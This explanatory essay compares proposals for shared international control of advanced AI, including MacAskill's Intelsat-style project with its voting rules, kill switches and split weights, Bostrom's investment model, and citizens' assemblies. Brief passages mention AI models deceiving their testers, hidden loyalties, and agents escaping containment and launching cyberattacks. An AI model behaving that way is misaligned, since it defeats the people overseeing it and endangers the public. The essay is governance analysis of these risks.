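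The new agreement also gave more say to countries with little money. Five or more members from the same region could share a board seat regardless of how much they had invested, up to a limit of five such seats. Every government had one vote in a separate assembly, which confirmed the director general and decided amendments to the treaty, but on general policy could mostly only make recommendations to the board. COMSAT stayed on as a contractor for six more years while Intelsat built up its own management.

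### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's version mostly copies the 1964 agreement. It divides ownership of the project as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that haven't joined |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Governments only |

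Countries are in good standing if they follow the project's rules for outsiders. They share the 10%, half of it equally and half in proportion to population. The founders pay for the project in proportion to their equity.

MacAskill doesn't say how the other eight founders would split their 15%. If they split it equally, each would own about 1.9% and pay about $19 billion towards a $1 trillion training run, roughly 7% of New Zealand's annual GDP. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would own only about 0.2%, below the 1% threshold for a board seat even though it is a founder.

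Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States can take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders. In the draft treaty, these include:

- which company develops the AI, and whether companies may own and sell the results;
- limits on what the model specification may contain;
- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights;
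- whether to refuse an applicant, and which countries are in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty and the enforcement of its rules.

The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project if they have real influence over a fairly small set of decisions. The United States would handle everything else day to day, which should make the plan easier for it to accept and less likely to get stuck in committees. For the plan to work, the set has to include every decision that could let the United States escape the other countries' control, and those countries have to be able to win or at least block the votes on them.

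### Counting the votes

The United States always has 52% of the equity, but its share of the votes depends on how much of the other 48% belongs to someone who can vote.

| Who votes | Voting points | US share | Points the US needs from others for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and all countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders, with other governments buying all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
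| Everyone | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The last row matches MacAskill's statement that the United States gets 52% of the votes. In that case, the United States needs nearly 15 points from other countries. The other eight founders own exactly 15 between them, so it would need almost all of those points or would have to make up the difference with votes from later members.

But the project would start in the first row, or perhaps the second. The 23 points go on sale in stages, and nobody will have bought them on the first day. Countries in good standing that haven't joined probably wouldn't vote either, since influence over decisions is a benefit of membership. If only the founders vote, the United States holds nearly 78% of the vote and passes the two-thirds test by itself.

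Later sales might not change this. Points that companies buy aren't counted, so the United States would stay at nearly 78% if companies bought all 23. If non-members in good standing can't vote, other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed anyone else's vote.

In the early years, then, only the two-thirds-of-founders test limits what the United States can pass. Six of the nine founders have to agree, so the United States needs five of the other eight. Four of those are its intelligence partners, and the other four are countries essential to making advanced chips. Either group can block a major decision if it stays united, so the United States needs support from at least one country in each. This is a stronger check than its 52% share suggests.

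No major decision can pass without the United States either, because the others have at most 48 points, well short of two thirds. The allies can stop the Americans from changing the model specification, but they can't change it themselves, even if all eight agree that it contains a dangerous mistake. Whoever writes the first version therefore has a large advantage, so the allies would be wise to settle its text before they pay anything.

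One way to make the share test work from the start is to require two thirds of all the equity, whether or not its owners can vote. The nine founders own 67 points and would need 66.7, so until other governments bought in, any founder with more than a third of a point could block any major decision. That is close to a unanimity rule, which the earlier worked example suggests would stop many sensible decisions.

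The other option is to cap the American vote at 40%, as Intelsat did in 1973, and share the excess equally among the other members. If the eight other founders owned equal amounts, each would then have 7.5% of the votes, and the United States would need four of them to reach two thirds. This requirement would be slightly weaker than the founders' test, but it wouldn't disappear when companies bought shares. Intelsat's 1973 rules also allowed decisions approved by all but three governors. That would suit a board of nine less well, because six allies could overrule the country that was paying for most of the project and hosting half its computers.

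### What the draft treaty leaves out

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the decisive test and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the appendix as a fuller version of the same proposal. But governments would sign the treaty, not the essay that precedes it, so the omission would change who controls the project.

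If only the founders vote, the United States could use its 78% to approve a new model specification, deploy the model and amend the treaty without any foreign votes. The draft would limit the specification, for example to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but a president with 78% of the votes could remove those limits. One government could then act without the others again, and the risk of abuse in the earlier worked example would rise from a fraction of a percent back to 10%.

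The United States could also keep this power indefinitely. Refusing an applicant is a major decision, so the United States could turn away any government whose purchase would bring the American share below two thirds. It could sell the 23 points to American companies instead. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion, and their money would help pay for the project without adding any votes.

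If the United States let other governments buy all 23 points, it would need 8 more points for a major decision, and one buyer could supply them. Membership is open to any country that pays and follows the rules, including autocracies. In a $1 trillion project, 8 points would cost $80 billion, which a few oil-rich monarchies could afford. Under the draft treaty, the United States and one such buyer could then rewrite the AI's specification against the wishes of all eight other founding democracies. The main proposal would prevent this because it requires six founders to agree, and the United States would be the only one in favor.

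Each major decision should require the agreement of six founders, and amending that rule should require at least six as well. Intelsat had a similar rule in 1964 for changes to the second of its two agreements, which dealt with money and contracts. After the committee recommended a change, two thirds of the members had to approve it, with one vote each.

### What the United States could still decide alone

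Even with the second test restored, the list of major decisions leaves out some dangerous choices. It includes "when to deploy a model", but the draft doesn't define deployment. If in-house use doesn't count, the United States could use a new model for weapons design or AI research after an ordinary vote, which it always wins.

Pausing a training run isn't on the list either. The project would follow a responsible scaling policy, a safety policy that would need approval from two thirds of the voting share. The allies could block a weak policy if they had enough votes. But judging whether a worrying test result called for a pause under the approved policy would presumably be an ordinary decision.

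The draft also bans members from training models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves, and members must accept oversight to ensure that these models can't automate much of AI research. Approval isn't a major decision, so the United States could permit its own military to train a large model outside the project and refuse permission to France or Japan. The oversight would still apply to the American model, but an AI that is bad at research could still be very good at controlling drones.

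Someone also has to decide which decisions are major. On Intelsat's board after 1973, the chair ruled on whether a question was substantial or procedural, and two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the chair. MacAskill's AGI draft has no such procedure. If the allies claimed that in-house use counted as deployment and the United States disagreed, the dispute would apparently go to an ordinary vote. Intelsat's founders had also agreed to set up an impartial tribunal for legal disputes. The AGI draft doesn't mention a tribunal, though one would be at least as useful here as another voting rule.

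Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, and no major decision can pass without American votes. The project could therefore never punish the United States for breaking the treaty unless the United States agreed. It would be fairer not to count the votes of a member accused of a violation. The other eight members could then find against the United States, although they would still need some way to make it comply.

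Finally, the arrangement is temporary. The draft sets a deadline for a permanent agreement of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's interim agreement set conditions for its successor, one of which was that every member should have a chance to help determine general policy. It also obliged the United States to call a conference. The AGI draft sets no conditions for the permanent agreement and has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. Five years after AGI could be very late, because an American lead might grow, and the United States would then have less reason each year to give up its majority. In 1964, by contrast, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the promise of later talks was worth something to the Europeans.

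### Switches and split keys

Votes matter only if the losing side has to accept the result. MacAskill's plan therefore includes physical safeguards: divided computers, kill switches and split model weights, which would stay encrypted until six founders agreed to unlock them.

The switches would change the balance of power more than any of the voting rules. Eight allies voting together have too few points to pause a training run, but under the simplest reading of the plan, one of them could use a switch to shut it down. Despite the drawbacks already described, the switches are the only way for the allies to stop work that the Americans want to continue.

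MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't tolerate the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would protect each country's property rights, and no foreign leader could turn off an American data centre. But it would be far less effective, because if the eight allies destroyed half the chips, the United States could still run half as many copies of the AI. Five million AI workers might be nearly as useful as ten million to a government trying to seize power.

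For the weights, MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979. For example, to split the secret number 7 between two people, someone could choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give one person the point (1, 10) and the other the point (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. Neither can find the number alone, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

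To require six people instead of two, use a curve with six unknown numbers:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other five numbers are random. Each of the nine founders gets a different point on the curve. Any six points are enough to work out all six numbers, including *s*, but five leave every value of *s* possible. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders so that five points don't make some values more likely than others. The secret would normally be a short key that decrypts the weights, because splitting the weights themselves this way would give every founder a file as large as the original.

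The United States has no special position under this rule. The safeguard is designed to make it get the agreement of five other founders before unlocking the weights, but any six of the other eight can unlock them without it. Since half the computers would be outside American territory, six allies with a copy of the encrypted file could in principle run the AI against American wishes. This is the only part of the plan where the United States could be overruled outright, and its negotiators would surely notice.

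A straightforward way to stop the United States from unlocking the weights alone would be to encrypt them twice. The United States would hold the only key to one layer, and the project would split the other key among the eight allies so that any five could rebuild it. But nobody could unlock the weights without the Americans, so a US president could keep a model locked that the allies urgently needed, for example to defend themselves against another AI. That risk may be acceptable, given that the United States already has a veto on deployment.

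The lock does little to protect a model in use, and the contractor's engineers would have access to the weights during training, before the finished model could be locked. The project could strengthen the lock by making each approval expire, with the chips erasing the decrypted weights after, say, a month unless six founders renewed it. This needs chips that the host country can't tamper with, and MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". The draft treaty leaves out the split weights, as it does the switches. It keeps only the division of the computers, so the country with the most votes would also have half the hardware and perhaps a complete copy of the AI.

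A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make a joint project undesirable. Split keys reduce this danger for the stored weights, since a thief would need to steal six of them, but they don't protect the training methods, which researchers can remember. Intelsat's members, by contrast, had free access to the inventions and technical data that came out of the work, and this was one of the main reasons the Europeans joined. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. That would limit leaks, but later members would vote on and pay for an AI they weren't allowed to examine.

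### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is feasible and desirable, and he prefers it to the other feasible options, but he says his specific proposals are almost certainly wrong in places. He is unhappy that the nine founders represent so few of the world's people, but accepts this because he doubts the United States would agree to anything broader.

MacAskill has three main worries. No government has run anything like this before, a committee of governments might make worse decisions than a company would, and one project with a monopoly on AGI could concentrate power more than several well-regulated companies. Yet he counts the monopoly, and the breathing space it would give the project, among the plan's two main benefits. If someone did capture the board, no comparable AI would exist elsewhere to resist them.

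MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress by only a fairly modest amount, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to make their AI do what people intend. If he is right about both, a joint project would have less danger to prevent, and its drawbacks would be harder to justify.

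He is more confident that someone should work out a good version in advance, in case a shock makes governments willing to sign one. But Forethought published the series as unfinished work and doesn't currently plan to develop it further. If the shock comes, diplomats in a hurry may use the only draft treaty available, which leaves out the founders' vote, the switches and the split weights.

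## Does shared control require one joint project?

Other critics share MacAskill's worry that merging AI efforts could create a monopoly, and so concentrate power in the way shared control is meant to prevent. Governments could instead share control of something narrower, such as permission to train a new model, while several companies or laboratories build the AI.

### The case against merging

Forethought, which published "Intelsat for AGI", has also published one of the most detailed versions of this objection. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one centralised Western project with several in terms of racing, power and security.

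A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. But the gain in safety may be small, because governments can also slow a race between companies by regulating them, and competitors sometimes make each other safer by finding faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible.

A merged American project could ease the race with China or intensify it. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead to slow down at a dangerous point without losing its lead. But China might merge its own efforts in response, or blockade Taiwan to hold the Americans back. A president who had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause.

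It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. Thieves would have fewer systems to break into, and the project could afford better protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought expects a merger to work better against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have the skill and even more reason to keep trying.

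Centralising development more clearly increases the risk of concentrated power. Competing developers have experts who could recognise a hidden loyalty in a rival's model, and they have a reason to expose it. They also sell their best AI because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could promise outside audits and wide access, but it could break those promises without losing customers to a rival. The Forethought researchers found the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but guessed that it would probably be harmful because it concentrates power. They thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

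Their objection is mostly to an American project, and it applies less to a joint one. Eight other governments could put their own auditors inside a joint project, which would replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide. But those governments would still have no comparable AI of their own if the project ignored them.

Better internal rules might make a centralised project safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development, but proposes several such rules. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject new training runs. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could send a representative to argue the case anonymously. A joint project could adopt all these rules. But a pause that staff can trigger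 protects people only while the project still has human staff, so the board would also have to limit how much research the project handed over to AI.

### MacAskill's temporary monopoly

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill made the opposite case. He would ban frontier training outside the joint project and have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that in exchange for a lead that let its developers pause and resume development. They could also work first on AI that is less useful to armies, and ban some dangerous uses.

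Suppose two American companies are two months apart, and the best Chinese company is eight months behind the leader. Testers discover that the leader's newest model is deceiving them, and a fix will take six months. If the leader pauses alone, its American rival overtakes it after two months. A merged American project could pause for six months and still be two months ahead of China. The lead over China would still limit how long the project could pause, and the merger might shrink that lead by provoking China to speed up.

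A regulator could also get those six months without a merger, by ordering both American companies to stop at the same time so that neither falls behind the other. The 2024 note suggests a similar arrangement, in which several projects would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. If several governments ran that body, they would share control of the most dangerous step without owning a laboratory.

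Democracies could also divide the work among several institutions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a design with four kinds of institution. They include an intergovernmental commission to establish a scientific view of the risks and a separate organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, neither of which would have to build AI.

But a licensing body would know less than the managers of a merged project. A company might train a model in secret, describe a new model as a minor update, or keep training while it challenged an order in court. The body would need inspectors in the data centres, and its orders would have to take effect before any appeal.

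### When are several projects safer?

Whether shared control requires one joint project depends on whether one bad project could do serious damage by itself. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing AI with a hidden loyalty. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one produces such an AI rises to about 14%, but the chance that all three do falls to 1 in 8,000. Three projects are much safer than one if two honest projects can expose and resist the third, but almost three times as dangerous if the first disloyal AI can win before anyone responds.

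Competitors probably help against a coup as long as their AI systems are similarly capable. They help much less if an AI escapes human control or shows terrorists how to make a biological weapon, because a careful company can't undo what a careless one has released. This difference explains much of the disagreement over whether shared control requires a single project. The 2024 note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with harmful goals of its own) below 10%. It acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher and that its greater concern about concentrated power might be mistaken.

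Forethought also suggests compromises. In one, a central project would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. The shared models could still be far behind the project's own, because the project would keep its newest model to itself, and even a short delay matters a great deal when research is speeding up.

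Another suggestion deals with this better by requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power takes account of improved methods as well as more chips. Because the rule uses a ratio rather than a number of months, competitors would get the weights sooner when progress sped up. But the leader would remain hugely powerful, and someone independent would have to measure how much computing power it had used.

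### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio wanted several laboratories from the start. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he was mainly concerned with "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he asked whether the world needed a "plan B" in case regulation failed to prevent misuse, extreme concentration of power or worse. He proposed that publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies form a network to develop safe and defensive AI. In comments to an American advisory committee, he called the network "decentralized, coordinated and multilateral".

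The laboratories would own what they built. A government could stop its own country's laboratory by withdrawing its funding, but the network would have no power over what companies trained. If one government took over its laboratory for its own purposes, the others would still have their own AI and researchers who understood how the captured system worked. This safeguard works only if their AI is good enough, since a model two years behind the frontier would be little use against an attack using the latest one. Sharing research would help the laboratories keep up, but would also give a captured laboratory more to misuse.

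Bengio's proposals have since become broader. Hemmadi (2025) reported that in October 2025 Bengio said Canada must join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argued for managing transformative AI as a global public good. After Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, Bengio objected to private individuals "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", according to Fortune (2026).

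By late 2026, Bengio was putting more emphasis on the danger of the race between companies. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own, while the developers of those agents said they were locked in a race. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Bengio has also written an open letter asking employees of frontier companies to consider leaving.

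It is hard to build public AI near the frontier and slow the race at the same time, because a public developer is one more competitor. A partnership that tries to reach the frontier has this problem, while the 2023 network largely avoids it if it sticks to safety and defence.

### One international laboratory

People who want a single public AI laboratory usually cite CERN. Its member governments run it together, pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. In an AI laboratory run this way, no government could pass a decision alone, and a majority could stop the work. This would restrain an abusive member better than a project in which one country owns 52%, though the host country could still send in police to seize the laboratory.

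The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a joint AI laboratory would have problems that physics laboratories don't. Its staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and one of them could steal a model before anyone had made it safe. The laboratory might also fail to keep up with private companies. Bostrom doubts that governments would currently agree to any version that could gain a commanding lead.

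Some proposals would make the competition illegal. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have the exclusive right to build advanced AI, and member countries would ban everyone else from trying. This would allow long pauses if the ban also worked in countries that hadn't joined. It would also be the arrangement that concentrates control the most, because nobody outside would have comparable AI if a group of members or the laboratory's managers took it over.

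The monopoly could be narrower, covering only the most dangerous capabilities. A proposal in Forethought's series on international projects would restrict these, above all automated AI research, while promoting helpful capabilities such as forecasting. Outsiders could then use capable AI to scrutinise the laboratory. Forethought is uncertain whether this is technically feasible. AI research is largely mathematics, programming and running experiments, so it would be hard to allow excellent AI for those tasks everywhere else while preventing people from combining them to automate AI research.

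### A partnership without the United States or China

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together. The group, which includes Bengio and researchers at the University of Oxford, calls these countries "bridge powers" because each has AI researchers and computers but not enough to keep up alone. The group argues that without a partnership, such a country must either depend on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier could cut off, or use less AI and fall behind.

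The partnership would have a few core facilities, so that enough good researchers worked in one place. Members would contribute money, computers, data or people, and share the rights to the results. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' oversight. The founders would decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally. The blueprint doesn't specify voting rules or who could halt a training run.

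Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would find it harder than a single country would to withhold AI from everyone else. A country that hosted a core facility would have some of the advantages that the United States has in "Intelsat for AGI". But no likely member is as dominant as the United States or as important to the others' defence, so the others would probably find it easier to resist an abusive host.

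Catching up with the United States is the hard part. In October 2025 it had AI computers equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000, about 7% as many. The European Union planned five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be a large increase, but EU commitments came to a little over €20 billion, while American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending, but they hope better methods can make up some of the difference, as happened with the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

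They also project much lower costs at the frontier than MacAskill does. They estimate that the largest training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, excluding staff. If costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion, compared with MacAskill's $1 trillion. A group of rich countries could afford $38 billion without much trouble, but $1 trillion is more than three times what all those American companies expected to spend in 2025.

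The blueprint is also optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that number includes people who emigrated long ago and may not want to return. The partnership would also need American chips, at least at first, so a US government that disliked it could block their sale.

If the partnership succeeded, its members would have their own AI but still no control over American AI. Their AI could be a strong check if they were a few months behind and progress was gradual. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be too long.

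Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need for some kind of cooperation. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes a Canadian call for a charter between Canada and the European Union. Such efforts could fall well short of building frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues only that middle powers can together preserve "meaningful technological agency", which they might do by sharing computers or bargaining jointly with suppliers.

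### Shares instead of votes

Under what Bostrom calls open global investment, AI would stay in private companies whose ownership is spread around the world, under rules set by the host government. This is close to the present arrangement and doesn't need a treaty or massive public spending. Bostrom also thinks established property law may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several.

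In his example of a single company, anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Other shares would carry 10 or 1,000 votes each and might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. No foreign country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. The figures are illustrative, but they show that ownership may bring little control. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the company and ordinary shares made up the rest, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. Anthropic's public investors are in a similar position.

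The company could refuse to build something dangerous, and the host government could forbid it. A plan would therefore need both to agree, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government. But Bostrom also expects progress to be too rapid for ordinary regulation to keep up, so officials might have to meet the managers constantly or work inside the company. Closer cooperation would make the government and the company less likely to stop each other.

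Bostrom suggests restraining an abusive host government by putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine governments held keys and four messages were needed, any six governments could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs. As with an expiring permission for autonomous weapons, the host could not easily defeat this by cutting off communications, because the data centres would stop without the messages. However, the host's engineers could still tamper with the equipment that checks the messages.

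Bostrom also expects wealthy and influential shareholders to resist a government that tries to seize the company. The boycott of Anthropic suggests that this protection is limited, since Amazon and Google's large stakes did not prevent it, and President Trump could do serious damage without seizing any shares. However, the ruling that blocked the boycott supports Bostrom's confidence in existing law.

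The most basic objection is that a shareholder's influence depends on wealth, whereas every citizen has one vote. Citizens can also support a law that costs the company money, while shareholders may profit when the company becomes more powerful at everyone else's expense. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though governments, pension funds or charities could buy shares for them. He replies that people in poor countries would probably have even less influence under an American national project.

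He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

The same calculation is less favourable to Bostrom when the alternative is a joint project. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share control equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. The nine founding countries in "Intelsat for AGI" have about 9% of the world's population, so their coefficient would be 0.91, about the same as for worldwide share ownership. If India joined, it would fall to about 0.73. These figures assume that everyone in the member countries has equal influence, which weighted voting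 would prevent, but Bostrom's figure also ignores shares with extra votes. By his own measure, a coalition that included a large, poorer democracy could be much more equal than a company with shareholders everywhere.

### Countries that can switch off each other's AI

Multi-sovereign deterrence assumes that several countries will have powerful AI and gives each a way to stop the others. The simplest form, called mutual assured AI malfunction, resembles nuclear deterrence. Countries watch each other's projects, and if one country seems close to a decisive advantage, the others sabotage its project. They might start with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

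This doesn't require joint ownership, and a country can defend itself without winning a vote. But an attack based on bad intelligence could start a war between nuclear powers. Spies could also miss the project. The Soviet Union hid the scale of a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and AI could let a future programme run with far fewer people who might reveal it.

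A more cooperative version relies less on spying. Countries would move most of their advanced chips to a few sites, where an international organisation would develop AI and monitor how members used it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the computers off remotely. If someone captured the organisation, countries with suitable weapons could destroy the sites, which is why they would be far from cities.

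The minority rule is much better than giving every leader a separate switch. In the earlier example, each of nine leaders had a 2% yearly chance of misusing a switch. If their decisions were independent, requiring three to act together would cut misuse from about one year in six to about one year in 1,600. A justified shutdown would still almost certainly go ahead if each leader had an 80% chance of supporting it. But three allies could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the others.

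The cooperative version would put most advanced chips under one organisation, so it would nearly be a single project, except that its members could destroy it. Like a coalition that includes autocracies, it would also protect governments from each other better than it protected their citizens. The countries best able to threaten the sites would include China and Russia, so the governments sharing control would not have to be elected.

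### The designs compared

| Design | Projects | Who owns the AI | Who can stop it | Main protection against one abusive member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelsat for AGI" | One | Member governments and investors | The United States or a group of founders; possibly any founder with a kill switch | Founders' votes, split weights and divided computers |
| Network of public laboratories | Several | Non-profit laboratories | Each laboratory, or the government that funds it | The other laboratories have their own AI |
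| Laboratory like CERN | One, alongside companies | Member governments | A majority of members | Equal votes, and competitors outside |
| Laboratory with exclusive rights | One | Member governments | The members, under rules they would have to agree | Votes only, since no comparable AI exists outside |
| Bridge-power partnership | One, alongside American and Chinese AI | Participating governments, with shared rights | For the founders to decide | Members of more equal strength |
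| Open global investment | One or several | Shareholders worldwide | The company or the host government; possibly a group of governments with keys | Property law, foreign data centres and keys |
| Cooperative deterrence | Nearly one | An international organisation, with access for members | Perhaps 30% of members | Remote shutdown, then force |
| Companies licensed by several governments | Several | Shareholders | The joint licensing body | The other governments' votes, and competing companies |
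| Companies regulated by one government | Several | Shareholders | The company or its government | Courts, elections and competing companies at home |

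## Could citizens oversee AI directly?

Under all of these designs, governments, managers or shareholders decide, and voters can at most replace a government afterwards. Some political theorists therefore want citizens to settle important questions about AI, usually through a citizens' assembly. Such assemblies are common on other subjects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 by November 2021, on matters from abortion to urban planning, according to DemNext's *AI governance*.

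### Why elected governments may not be enough

Voters have to choose one candidate for every issue at once. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still vote for a president who wants to speed it up, because they agree about taxes. In the United States, the gap between voters and their government on AI looks large. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September.

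*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause. The 63% may overstate support for pausing AI itself, because the pause also covered building data centres, which people can oppose for other reasons.

These polls measure how fast people want AI to develop, and we learn very little from them about whom people trust to control it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, calls it an open question who should regulate AI, and thinks polls can give only broad indications. An older survey by OpenAI and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, which questioned a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, came a little closer. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that,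 in the early results, nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust its AI for everyone in secret, and people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users. A regulator, an assembly or a better-run company could all satisfy that wish, so supporters of joint control or of assemblies can't claim that the public has asked for either.

People outside the United States have a simpler complaint, which is that they can't vote in American elections. Chinese citizens can't vote their own government out either. Even the coalition of nine democracies would leave most of the world without a vote.

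Some decisions about AI also depend on values more than on expertise. Austin quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Engineers can estimate how many bad things to expect, but they aren't trained to judge how many are worth accepting.

### The stag hunt

The most ambitious recent proposal is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They published it eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the race would continue anyway. The companies are racing each other, and so are the United States and China. American companies and officials use the international race as their main argument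 against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after the hare.

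Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one side can get by racing. The numbers in the table are illustrative. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B races, A does better by racing. So A should do whatever it expects B to do.

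Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. A country that is 60% confident its rival will slow down will race, but at 70% it will slow down, even though its goals haven't changed.

Confidence is harder to achieve with more players. If a single racer spoils the slowdown for everyone, and a company thinks each of its four rivals is 90% likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all four keep it is only 66%. That is just under the threshold, so the company races even though it trusts each rival.

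But the argument depends on both sides preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If A's payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, A will race whatever B does, and only a penalty, not better information about B, would change that. A government that expected its lead to become a decisive advantage might well see the payoffs this way, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he does. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. Their reply is convincing if the main danger is an AI that escapes human control, because it would threaten its own makers too, but it is less convincing to a leader who trusts the engineers and worries mostly about the other country.

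### Why rivals might want a witness

If fear drives the race, each side needs to see that the others have slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so the evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Landemore and Tang think this would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, because the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. They conclude that a slowdown needs both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and national governments.

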